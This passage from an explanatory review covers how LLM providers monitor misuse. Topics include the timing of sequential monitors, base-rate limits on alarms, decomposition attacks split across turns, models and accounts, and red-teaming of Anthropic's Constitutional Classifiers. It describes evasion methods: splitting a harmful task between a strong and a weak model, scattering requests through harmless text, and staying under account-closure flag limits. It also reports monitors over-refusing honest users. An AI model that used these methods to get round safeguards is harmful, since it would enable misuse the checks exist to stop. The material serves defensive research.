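If the shop halts a conversation when M reaches 20, it will interrupt at most 5% of ordinary conversations, however long they last.

*E-valuator* (2025) and *CURA* (2026) use tests of this kind to predict whether an agent will fail at its task, not whether a user is misusing it. *CURA* reports a false-alarm rate of 9.7% against a limit of 10%. Its test gave earlier warnings than an alarm without this guarantee, but caught fewer failures. For the shop, the guarantee would also depend on the 10% figure being right for its real customers. A new product or a popular complaint could change what they ask about and make that figure wrong.

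The limit also delays detection. Three suspicious messages in a row raise M to 27, which is enough to halt the conversation. But if only 30% of an attack's messages look suspicious, M would take at least nineteen messages on average to reach 20, and a customer needs only fourteen answers to work out the code.

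## Catching the harm at the right moment

If the customer worked out the code from the fourteenth answer, a flag on the nineteenth message comes too late to help the shop. Flagging the first message would be early enough, but the monitor can't yet tell the customer from an employee with an innocent question. The sequential monitor's designers gave full credit for a flag on the first request. Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford built their benchmark to measure timing as well, and credit a monitor only if its first flag falls within what they call the harm window.

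### The harm window

They define a decomposition attack as a series of requests that together achieve a harmful goal no single request achieves alone. Individual requests can still be harmful in themselves. For example, a request to open someone else's account can be one part of a larger fraud.

Under this definition, harm happens only when the agent acts, so Pramod and colleagues look for it in the agent's messages rather than the user's. The harm window opens at the message where the agent first commits to any harmful action. It closes when the agent carries out the overall goal, normally with a tool call, the command an agent uses to send an email or open a file.

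Suppose the shop's assistant can open files and send email, and a customer wants it to send the staff code to an outside address. In the first eight messages, the assistant reads a public page about staff discounts and drafts a cover note. In message 9 it says it will open the restricted file containing the code. In message 15 it says it will email the code, and in message 16 it does. The harm window runs from message 9 to message 16.

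A flag on message 6 is early because the assistant has only read a public page and drafted a note. It does the same for honest customers, so a shop that halts conversations at this point will interrupt their work too. A flag on message 17 is late because the email has already been sent. Only the first flag counts, since in practice it would end the conversation, so a monitor that flags message 6 gets no credit for the flag it would have raised on message 9.

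The median window in the benchmark is ten messages long, and the longest is 60. In 423 of the 1,059 conversations with a labelled window, the agent's first harmful commitment was also its commitment to the overall goal. In those conversations, the monitor had very little time because the window closed with the next tool call.

The window suits agents that take actions better than the fourteen yes-or-no questions, where no reply is harmful on its own. The model that labelled the data found no concretely harmful action in another 105 conversations, and Pramod and colleagues left those out of the timing results. The results therefore cover only attacks with at least one recognisably harmful step.

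### High recall, poor timing

The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts, including the 1,165 conversations built from DecomposedHarm's requests, 582 more with harmless requests mixed in, and 1,644 in which the agent refuses. The remaining 2,828 test prompt injection. Flagging at the right moment was much easier in these, and 95% of the best monitor's first flags fell inside a window that is usually two messages long.

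Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations, 14 using prompted language models and three using guard models, under the same 10% limit on false alarms. One of the prompted monitors calls its model twice. The first call picks out at least five quotations that bear on whether the agent is behaving suspiciously, and the second scores only those quotations and the user's opening request.

They also report AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With Gemma 4, AUC was 0.90 for the monitor that read one message at a time and 0.96 for the one that read the whole conversation and rated its purpose. Neither AUC nor recall depends on when the monitor flagged the conversation.

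The table shows Gemma 4's results on split-up requests. Recall is slightly lower than in the earlier comparison because these figures include the conversations with mixed-in requests.

| What the monitor reads and rates | Recall | First flag in window, best threshold | First flag in window, threshold set beforehand | First flag early, threshold set beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message only | 78.4% | 33.4% | 33.4% | 43.5% |
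| Whole conversation, overall purpose | 95.6% | 16.6% | 3.8% | 88.8% |
| Whole conversation, latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 21.4% | 74.0% |
| Quotations from the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% | 37.8% | 52.0% |

The monitor with the highest recall had the worst timing. Even the quotation monitor raised its first flag inside the window in only about half of the harmful conversations. Late flags were rare, at no more than 3% for any of these monitors, so when a monitor caught an attack at the wrong time, it was nearly always too early.

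The threshold matters more for timing than for recall. A lower threshold catches more attacks, but it also makes the monitor react to weaker evidence, which comes earlier in the conversation. For the "best threshold" column, Pramod and colleagues chose the permitted threshold that gave the best timing on the test conversations, which an operator can't do with future customers' conversations. When they instead set the threshold using 58 harmless conversations they had set aside, the quotation monitor's share fell from 49.5% to 37.8%. Across 500 random choices of the set-aside conversations, the share averaged 35.9%.

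The second procedure also changes the ranking of the monitors. With the best threshold, the monitor that rated the latest action in context did better than the one that read a single message. With a threshold set beforehand, it did worse and flagged 13% of harmless conversations, which was over the limit. Context helps a monitor catch split-up requests, but these results don't show that it reliably helps catch them at the right moment.

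### Were the early flags mistakes?

Some of the poor timing comes from how Pramod and colleagues count well-timed flags. The monitor that rated the overall purpose could flag any message, including the user's, and it often flagged the request just before the agent's first harmful commitment. The window opens with the agent's reply, so that flag came one message too early to count. When the researchers used only the monitor's scores for the agent's messages, its share of well-timed flags rose from 16.6% to 41.0%. For the shop, a flag on the customer's request to open the restricted file would be about as useful as a flag on the assistant's promise to do it.

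Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of the other early flags, seven from each of three monitors, to see what had triggered them. Eighteen fell on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message that the agent hadn't yet sent. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, so the label was probably a few messages late. Only one had no harmful content before it. The sample is small, but it suggests that such flags usually had a real basis.

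The monitors score higher when the window is more forgiving. If it opens four messages sooner, the quotation monitor's share rises from 49.5% to 63.3%. If it opens 16 messages sooner, the five monitors in this comparison score between 70% and 86%.

An early flag on a real attack stops the attack, but a monitor that reacts to preparation may also interrupt more harmless conversations than its false-positive rate predicts. That rate is measured on the benchmark's own harmless conversations, and real customers may do more things that resemble preparation. An early flag also gives a reviewer little evidence. Someone who reads only the first six messages of the shop conversation will see a discount page and a cover note, and may well dismiss the alarm.

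The message that starts the window is also uncertain. Claude Opus 5 chose it for every split-up conversation, without seeing the stated goal. GPT-5.6 Sol then labelled 40 of the conversations independently and chose the same message in 27. The two models mostly disagreed about whether an action was harmful, which is harder to settle than which of two neighbouring messages starts the window. Given this much disagreement, a difference of a few points between two monitors' timing means little.

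### When the agent is about to refuse

An early flag can also interrupt a conversation in which the agent would have refused. The earlier finding that monitors flag many such conversations came from transcripts in which the agent refused at its first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues made two more versions of each transcript, one in which the agent refused at the final goal and one in which it refused somewhere in between.

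With Gemma 4, the monitor that rated the latest action flagged 47% of the conversations when the agent refused at the first harmful step, 74% when it refused at a step in between, and 83% when it refused at the final goal. The increase is reasonable, because in the later versions the agent had already done something harmful before it refused. The 47% is harder to defend, because the agent never committed to anything harmful in those conversations.

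This monitor rated the refusals as harmless, with scores close to 1 out of 10. Its false alarms came from the earlier messages, which are identical in the version where the agent complies, so a monitor that flags them will flag both versions, however accurately it scores refusals. The monitor that rated the overall purpose also gave the refusal itself a high score, 9.3 on average.

Across ten models, the monitors that rated the agent's actions partly distinguished harmful conversations from the versions that ended in a refusal at the first harmful step, with AUCs between 0.76 and 0.91. But a threshold that keeps false alarms under 10% in ordinary conversations is too low to separate the two.

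How often this would happen in practice depends on how often the agent refuses, and the benchmark can't show that because Gemma 4 wrote the refusals along with the rest of these conversations. Pramod and colleagues warn that unrealistic tool results could give a monitor clues it wouldn't have elsewhere. They also say that good results here can't be used to judge how a monitor would do against an attacker who deliberately tries to avoid detection.

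### Asking before stopping

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, trained a monitor to intervene at the right time. For each unsafe run of an agent, their training data marks the step at which the risk first becomes visible, the step that breaks the rules, and the last step at which an intervention would still prevent the harm. The monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out, and can let the agent continue, ask for clarification, or stop it.

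In training, the monitor's reward depends on the stage. Before any risk is visible, the monitor gains a point for letting the agent continue and loses one for asking a question or stopping it. Once a risk is visible but the agent hasn't broken a rule, the monitor gains one point for asking and half a point for stopping the agent. At the last preventable step, it gains points only for stopping the agent.

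In the shop, this would mean asking the customer why they need the restricted file before halting the conversation. An employee could answer in a few seconds, but an attacker could lie, so the monitor would still have to be ready to stop the email.

The smaller of the monitor's two versions first intervened at the last preventable step in 29.7% of unsafe runs, one step before it in 29.4%, and earlier still in 19.5%. In the other 21.3%, it intervened too late or never. Part of its training used its own false alarms to teach it when not to intervene. Compared with a version trained only on the stage rewards, the full training reduced the earliest interventions from 22.8% to 19.5%, but late or missing interventions rose slightly, from 20.2% to 21.3%. The monitor's timing was therefore mostly in place before the false-alarm training.

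The full version also interrupted 20% of safe runs, twice the limit in the Oxford tests. The larger version missed 10.9% of unsafe runs but interrupted 25% of safe ones. The timing percentages aren't comparable with those of Pramod and colleagues, because Gu and colleagues define timely differently and include many agent failures that don't involve a malicious user. Their comparison does show that a low miss rate can be misleading. Two other monitors failed to intervene in time in only 4.7% and 8.2% of unsafe runs, but they flagged 65% and 59% of the safe ones.

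*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) describes a monitor that gives the assistant private feedback on each turn, ranging from no intervention, through probing the user's intent or reshaping the answer, to an explicit refusal. The paper warns that aggressive intervention makes assistants refuse harmless requests. With graded responses, an operator could have the assistant ask a question when the evidence is weak and refuse only when it is strong, so an early flag would do less damage.

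### What a flag is worth when attacks are rare

In the shop's example week, about one conversation in 500 was an attack. Suppose that in real traffic it is only one in 10,000. The share of flags that are correct is then

Share correct = (recall × b) / (recall × b + false-positive rate × (1 − b))

where b is the base rate, the share of all conversations that are harmful. In a million conversations, 100 would be harmful, and a monitor with 95% recall would catch 95 of them.

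| False-positive rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,990 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 9,999 | about 1 in 106 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | 100 | about 1 in 2 |

Better recall would hardly help, because even a monitor that caught all 100 attacks would be right only about once in 1,000 flags at a 10% false-positive rate. Cutting that rate to 0.1% would make each flag about 90 times as likely to be correct, but most of the Oxford monitors built on Gemma 4 couldn't meet even a 2% limit.

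The figures are worse when flags must also be well timed. With its threshold set beforehand, the quotation monitor flagged 8% of harmless conversations and placed its first flag in the window in 37.8% of harmful ones. At the same base rate, about one flag in 2,100 would be both correct and well timed. This is only a rough guide, because real conversations will differ from those in the benchmark.

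Computer security researchers faced the same problem long before language models. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small computer network that logs a million records a day, of which 20 come from intruders. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that caught all 20 could wrongly flag only about one harmless record in 100,000. With the same false alarm rate, a detector that caught just 70% of the intruder records would still have 58% of its alarms be real, so missing many more intruder records lowers that share much less than a small rise in false alarms does. Axelsson assumed these numbers rather than measuring them, but he doubted that detectors could achieve such a low false alarm rate.

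He also argued that if false alarms were frequent, the person responsible would learn to ignore all alarms, even when there were few enough to investigate. He noted that security specialists already knew the best time to get past an ordinary burglar alarm is during the day, when staff are used to it going off for no reason.

Human reviewers may also be too slow. If a reviewer spent two minutes on each flag, the false alarms from a million conversations at a 10% rate would take about 3,300 hours. With a median harm window of ten messages, an agent could easily finish the harmful task before a reviewer reached even a well-timed flag. Halting flagged conversations automatically would avoid the delay, but at that false-positive rate it would cut off one honest customer in ten.

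## Requests spread over separate conversations and accounts

A monitor that reads a whole conversation can connect the fourteen yes-or-no questions only if the customer asks them all in the same chat. If each question is in a new chat, the monitor can check only one question at a time, as a per-message check does.

Using several accounts makes the questions even harder to connect. Chats from one account share a user name, but different accounts may share only a payment card or an internet address, or nothing.

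Separate conversations can also make the models themselves less likely to refuse. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested nine models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on two harmful tasks, each split into parts. The attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time with all the parts in one message, 26% with the parts in successive turns of one conversation, and 37.4% with each part in its own conversation. The paper counted an attack as successful if it produced half of the items on a checklist, so a success was not always a finished product. At least two of the models were no more vulnerable to separate conversations than to a single message.

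### Dividing a task between two models

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) gave an early demonstration of splitting a task across more than one model. The attacker has access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weak model that will attempt them but often fails. The attacker sends the difficult but harmless part of the task to the strong model and leaves the easy but harmful part to the weak one.

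In one test, the attacker wanted working code with a deliberate security flaw. In the most striking case, two models together succeeded on 43% of 300 tasks, while each succeeded on less than 3% alone. Splitting the task but giving both parts to the same model hardly helped, so the gain came from combining different models. The gain was smaller when the weak model was already fairly good at the task. One such model went from 25% alone to 31% with the best partner. The exact rates are uncertain because GPT-4 judged the results and another model wrote the tasks.

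The strong model wrote only ordinary, secure code, so its developer had nothing to block. If the weak model runs on the attacker's own computer, no provider receives the harmful request. Even if the strong model's provider kept every message, it would find only a programming exercise. A provider's records can therefore reveal a divided task only if enough of its parts go through that provider. Jones and colleagues conclude that developers should test what their models make possible when combined with other models.

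### Keeping a record for each user

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested stateful defences that keep a record for each user. They first needed questions that a strong model would refuse and a weak one couldn't answer. Existing tests were unsuitable because two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of the questions in a leading set on dangerous knowledge. They had a model write thousands of new questions and kept 50 on biology that met both conditions.

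A weak model divided each multiple-choice question into parts, sent them to a strong model and combined the answers. Against GPT-5, an improved version of this method chose the right answer 50.6% of the time, compared with 18.7% for the best of four jailbreaks. Guessing among the four options would be right 25% of the time. Jailbreaks did as well as this method or better against some models that refused less often.

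The parts of divided questions were also harder to detect than the jailbreaks. The researchers trained Llama Guard on examples of each kind of attack and had it classify one message at a time. Its AUC was 0.89 for jailbreaks and 0.76 for divided questions.

The simplest way to judge users instead of messages is to read each user's most recent messages, but a user can push the harmful ones out of range by asking enough harmless questions. Brown and colleagues therefore kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious messages, however old, and had a language model judge them together. In the shop, the questions about the code would stay on this list even if the customer asked only about deliveries for the next month.

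With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the list raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. The specially trained Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, which suggests that the benefit depends on how well the judge detects patterns across messages.

The list also held its precision better than the single-message check when harmful messages were rare. At settings that caught 90% of harmful cases, between 13% and 19% of the list's flags were correct, even when only one message in 4,000 was harmful. For the single-message check, that share fell from 16% to almost zero. More than four in five of the list's flags were still wrong. The paper calls this share a false-positive rate, but it is one minus the precision, so it doesn't show what share of harmless users the defence would flag. The harmless users in the test also asked parts of questions about dangerous subjects, though only questions that models normally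 answer. Ordinary customers should be easier than these users to tell apart from attackers.

Isak and Dressman's monitor stores a checklist for each user instead of their messages. Experts list the components that each kind of attack requires. After every conversation, a language model reads the assistant's replies and ticks the components they supplied. The ticks carry over between conversations, and the monitor flags the user once they cover a large enough share of any list. The shop could list the fourteen facts that identify its code and flag any customer who had learned ten of them, however many chats it took.

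This monitor caught 75.0% of attacks, compared with 44.6% for a model that judged each conversation separately. A record of the 20 most suspicious messages caught 72.0% but was easier to overwhelm. When the researchers repeated one session's messages 25 times, the record's recall was 43% and the checklist's was 66%.

The checklist can't catch an attack that nobody has listed. Judging from its reported scores, it flagged about 4% of the harmless cases in a test with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. Isak and Dressman assume, as the 2025 study does, that each attacker uses a single account.

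### Finding the same activity under different names

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that compares traffic across accounts (*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, 2026). An ordinary monitor first gives each new request a suspicion score. The system then turns the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and adds it to the nearest group of earlier conversations. When a group has collected enough suspicious material, or a single request scores highly, a language model reads the group's most suspicious conversations together and decides whether to refuse the new request. Most requests never reach this step, so the system adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

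The researchers hid attacks on computer security exercises among ordinary coding and web tasks. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of the attack's requests.

| Harmless traffic relative to attacks | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
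| 100 times | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Comparing accounts helped at both levels, but these attacks were far more common than the one conversation in 10,000 assumed earlier. Brown and colleagues found that this advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, so it could be much smaller at a large service.

Six red teamers then attacked the monitor for two months, with full access to its workings and 1,159 user IDs. They found that changing the vocabulary could spread related requests over several groups and delay a flag. The developers responded by having the monitor check several neighbouring groups at once.

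The researchers designed the monitor to catch divided tasks, but it also caught ordinary jailbreaks. The red teamers kept reusing variants of the same prompt, even after switching user IDs, so the monitor could compare each failed attempt with the next. A check that sees only one message at a time can't make this comparison. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) calls close similarity among refused prompts a strong indicator of repeated jailbreak attempts.

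Socratic questioning is harder to detect than scattershot prompting, because the questions differ from one another and models answer most of them. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided 600 harmful goals into five questions each and sent them to eight models. The models refused 3.2% of the questions outright and another 7.2% in part, so a defender who searches only refusals will miss most of the questions.

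Finding the related questions is also harder. Standard search tools look for similar wording or subject matter, but the parts of a divided task may share little except their purpose. Liao and colleagues trained a small retrieval model to find earlier questions that serve the same hidden goal, and it outperformed much larger general-purpose models.

### What closing an account achieves

A provider can also use its records to close accounts, as Anthropic did in the 2025 espionage case. Suppose the shop closes an account at its fifth flag. Each time the customer asks for the code, there is a 1% chance of getting it without a flag, a 50% chance of a flag, and a 49% chance of a refusal with no flag. The unflagged refusals change nothing, so the customer fails only if five flags come before the first success. Each time one of these two outcomes occurs, the chance that it is a flag is 0.5/0.51,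 or about 98%. So

P(success before closure) = 1 − (0.5 / 0.51)^5 ≈ 9.4%

The customer makes about nine attempts on average before the account closes or the code leaks. Without closure, the chance of success would keep growing with every attempt. But if the customer has 20 accounts that the shop treats as unrelated, all 20 must close before the shop is safe:

P(success on any of 20 accounts) = 1 − (0.5 / 0.51)^100 ≈ 86%

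If the shop links the 20 accounts and closes them together at the fifth flag, the chance falls back to 9.4%. The table compares this with improving the filter.

| Filter | 20 linked accounts | 20 unlinked accounts |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 9.4% | 86% |
| Flags 90% of attempts instead of 50% | 5.4% | 67% |
| Unflagged success on 0.1% of attempts instead of 1% | 1.0% | 18% |

With linking, the original filter protects the shop better than a filter that makes leaks ten times rarer does without linking. These figures assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, independent of the others.

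The filter still determines how many accounts the customer needs, on average about 11 with the original filter and about 100 with the one that leaks ten times less often. If each new account costs $20, the code costs about $210 or $2,000, respectively. In the 2025 study, Brown and colleagues suggest that providers could raise this cost with stricter identity or payment checks, and note that switching between new accounts may itself look unusual. Isak and Dressman propose linking accounts by payment method, device or internet address, which are harder to vary than a user name, but they haven't tested this.

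### When nothing connects the accounts

Suppose fourteen new accounts each ask the shop's assistant one question about the code. The accounts could belong to fourteen employees or to one customer, and the shop's logs might be identical in both cases. The cases differ only in who puts the answers together afterwards. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that no monitor can use the logs alone to tell two such cases apart, however well it understands the messages.

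The provider can then stop attacks only by refusing some honest users too. Assume that the attacker needs every part of the task and gets one try at each. The cheapest defence is to refuse whichever part the fewest honest users want. If c honest users ask for that part and the provider is willing to turn away B of them on average, then

Lowest possible attack success rate = 1 − B / c

or zero if B is at least c. With 20 such users, the provider can stop every attack by refusing all 20, or half of the attacks by refusing ten on average.

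The trade-off improves when honest users keep returning under accounts that the provider recognises. If the shop's employees always use their staff accounts, the assistant can answer their questions about the code and refuse everyone else's. In a simulation of such a favourable case, Sun and colleagues could stop every attack by refusing about 0.8% of the harmless requests for the same information. They had to refuse 17.5% when honest users also came from unrecognised accounts. Retries weakened the defence even in the favourable case. At a similar refusal rate for harmless requests, attacks succeeded 37% of the time with two attempts at each part and 92% with sixteen.

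They also tested ten policies, including one with no defence. Each policy was allowed to refuse at most 1% of harmless requests for the same information and 0.5% of unrelated ones. None stopped the attacks within those limits, and the best policy that met both limits in the main test still let 97.6% of attacks through. A policy given perfect information about what each request supplied stopped every attack, but also refused 22% of the matching harmless requests.

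The researchers deliberately made the test hard by including 11,393 harmless requests that ask for exactly the same things as the 91 attacks, arranged so that wording could not identify the attacker. The cross-account monitor had an easier task, because security exercises stand out among ordinary coding work and its red teamers reused their prompts. Sun and colleagues' results show that a provider facing careful attackers needs evidence from outside the messages, such as a verified identity, or some way of making new accounts expensive. Because the traffic was artificial, the results don't show how often real attackers hide this well.

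### The cost to honest users

All of these defences require the provider to keep information about what people have asked. Liao and colleagues name privacy, consent, retention and access control among the limitations of their approach. A list of each user's 30 most suspicious messages is especially sensitive, since it could include questions about an illness or a crime the user has suffered. A checklist requires less information, because the provider only has to store which items were ticked to keep a running total. But a reviewer checking whether a flag is correct will usually have to read the messages.

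Keeping records for longer also increases the risk of closing an honest customer's account. Suppose the shop's filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, its errors are independent, and flags never expire. A customer who sends 200 messages in a year then has about a 5% chance of reaching five flags. If the shop clears the flags every month, that chance falls below one in 100,000. But an attacker who can tell when they have been flagged can then stop at the fourth flag each month and start again the next. With the same odds as before, they have a 61% chance of getting the code within a year from a single account.

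People who share an account are much more likely to lose it. If ten colleagues use one login and each sends 200 messages a year, they will almost certainly lose it within a year if flags never expire. If flags are cleared every month, the chance is still more than one in four. Linking accounts by internet address can have the same effect on people who have never met, because everyone in an office or a university may appear to share one address. The shop could count flags per person or per message instead of per account, but it would first have to know how many people use each login.

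Security researchers are hard to distinguish from attackers because they send the same requests. Brown and colleagues (2026) treated computer security practice exercises as forbidden in their tests, but said they weren't recommending this as a real policy. A provider that adopted it would flag students along with criminals. It could register testers' accounts in advance, but that would miss people who test chatbots in their spare time, like those Inie and colleagues interviewed. A provider could also have a person review each case before closing an account and allow appeals afterwards. Both would correct some mistakes, but they would require keeping messages for longer and showing them to more people.

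## A deployed defence: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Most of the monitors described so far have run only in experiments, but Anthropic uses one defence, Constitutional Classifiers, on models it sells. Its researchers have described two versions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents the first, which checks requests and replies separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor that checks them together.

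Anthropic designed the classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks, strategies that reliably get detailed answers to most of the harmful questions in a subject. Sharma and colleagues reason that an amateur trying to make a chemical or biological weapon would need correct answers at many stages and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. A trick that works on one question in ten would therefore help them little. The shop needs a stricter standard because a single leak reveals its code.

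### From written rules to classifiers

The constitution is a list of plain-language rules about what a model may and may not discuss. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of school chemistry but forbid help with obtaining restricted chemicals. The shop's rules might let the assistant say how many digits the code has and when it expires, but forbid it from saying anything that narrows down the digits.

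A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse then writes requests that cover the rules, along with harmful and harmless replies. To get more examples, the researchers use software to translate and paraphrase these and to combine them with known kinds of jailbreak. A model also invents new attacks, some lasting several turns. The researchers add ordinary harmless text and train two classifiers on the result. If a new danger appears, they can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

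The input classifier reads what the user sends. The output classifier reads only the reply, and after each token it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply. The user has already seen everything before that point, so a late stop leaks something, while an early one may cut off a harmless answer. The system can't take back a stop, so the researchers gradually changed the training to use the classifier's highest score so far instead of its latest:

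Score after t tokens = max(s_1, s_2, …, s_t)

During training, one overconfident score early in a harmless reply counts as an error for the rest of that reply, so the classifier learns not to give a high harm score until there is good evidence.

### Red teaming the prototype

To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs such bounty programmes, and about 183 actively took part. The participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate from usage logs that the participants spent about 4,700 hours trying, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400.

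A model without safeguards wrote the reference answers, and a model judge checked how many of their main points each participant's answers contained. None of the 113 reports contained half the reference detail on all ten questions, though nine did on more than six. When answers had to match the full reference detail, no report covered more than five questions. The best participant covered six by combining several reports. The researchers traced one report's apparent success on all ten questions to a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

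However, the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Blocking attacks is easier for a system that refuses so many requests. The trial showed that classifiers could stop universal jailbreaks, but not that they could do so with a refusal rate low enough for Anthropic to deploy them.

The scoring also had weaknesses. The best reports mostly relied on asking a milder version of a question, which is close to Socratic questioning, or on getting very long replies that scored points by including a lot of material. Sharma and colleagues think the scores greatly overstated how useful many of these replies were. Participants also tried gradual escalation and splitting a task into innocent-looking parts, but neither was a main strategy in the best reports.

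A trial with easier questions might also have ended differently, since only four reports contained a sufficiently detailed answer to the hardest question, compared with more than 30 for the easiest. The bounty rules may have biased the result in both directions. Participants learned which of their answers had passed, which an amateur attacker wouldn't know, but they had little reason to seek a better answer once they had one with half the detail of the reference.

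Sharma and colleagues offer an illustration, not an estimate, of how the result relates to real harm. They treat a weapons project as a chain of steps and, based on the best participant's score, give the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each one. If the steps are independent, the chance of detailed answers to all of ten steps is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But if a jailbreak works on some kinds of question and not others, an attacker who needs only the vulnerable kind would do far better.

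### A version that people could use

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers, more examples of permitted content and rules that covered only chemical weapons. They tested it automatically on thousands of jailbreak attempts of kinds they had left out of the training data. The classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 more refusals, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

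This is a large improvement, but the attacks were fixed in advance and couldn't adapt to the new classifiers. The researchers also used their jailbreak dataset to choose the thresholds, which may have made the result look slightly better. The extra refusals disproportionately affected people asking about chemistry. When the researchers applied the same methods to the broader set of weapons in the human trial, the system refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic.

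A smaller comparison tested each safeguard on a random sample of prompts from the human trial. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safeguards and 14% against one with refusal training. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The rate without safeguards was probably low because participants tended to change the question to get past the classifiers, so refusal training might have helped more against blunter requests.

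### Why the reply needs its request

In further tests, Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of weakness in the older design. Some attacks scattered a request through a larger harmless text, so the input classifier missed it. Others made the model write replies whose meaning depended on the request, so the output classifier missed those replies. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that examining replies in isolation leaves a system vulnerable. Glukhov and colleagues had made the same point in theory with their proof about disguised replies.

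The replacement, called an exchange classifier, first checks the request alone. As the model writes its reply, the classifier repeatedly checks the reply together with the conversation that led to it. The researchers didn't have to train a new kind of classifier, because their existing input classifier also worked well when they gave it the reply. They expected the exchange classifier to help with scattered requests too, since the model often reassembles the pieces as it answers.

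Anthropic ran another bounty programme with eight target questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gave. Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours each to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

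Two vulnerabilities are too few for a firm comparison. If the exchange classifier were no better than the older system, it would still do at least this well about a quarter of the time. A stronger reason to expect an improvement is that the exchange classifier has information that the output classifier lacks.

Cunningham and colleagues also measured how two of the attacks that got past the older system affected Claude Opus 4's answers to difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. Attackers who get past the classifiers can therefore still end up with worse answers, though the difference between the two attacks suggests that they may find methods that reduce accuracy less.

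### A cheap first check and a costlier second one

The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the older pair, so Cunningham and colleagues split the work into two stages. A small classifier screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger, more accurate one. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because a flag only triggers another check.

Suppose the large check costs one cent per message and the small one costs a third of a cent. Checking 1,000 messages with the large one would cost $10. If the small one screens all 1,000 and sends 100 to the large one, the total is about $4.33, 77% of it for the small check. These are roughly the proportions in the paper. The two-stage system also used newer classifiers and more efficient software, and with these it cost less than a fifth as much as the single exchange classifier.

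The second stage can only catch what the first stage passes on, so Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from their earlier red teaming. An attack unlike those examples might still get past the first stage.

OpenAI also uses two stages, but Cunningham and colleagues note that its first stage looks for dangerous topics, while theirs looks for attempted jailbreaks. A topic filter should be harder to fool with a disguised request, but it will also send harmless questions, such as biology homework, to the second stage.

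In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. As a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers at every token, and the probe combines them into one probability of harm:

p_t = σ(w · h_t + b)

Here h_t represents the model's internal activations at token t, w and b are weights learned in training, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The model has already computed h_t to write its reply, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token and a small separate classifier needs 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

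The problem of early flags also arises within a single reply when training the probe. Two replies can begin with the same harmless sentence, but only one may later turn harmful. Giving every token equal weight in training would push the score for the shared sentence towards 50%. The researchers gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so the probe could treat the opening as harmless. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't stop a reply.

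If the probe flags an exchange, a separate classifier also scores it, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The combination worked better than either part alone. The probe's and classifier's scores agreed less than those of two separate classifiers, so the probe and the classifier could each make up for some of the other's mistakes.

| System | Running cost, older system = 100% | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
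|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

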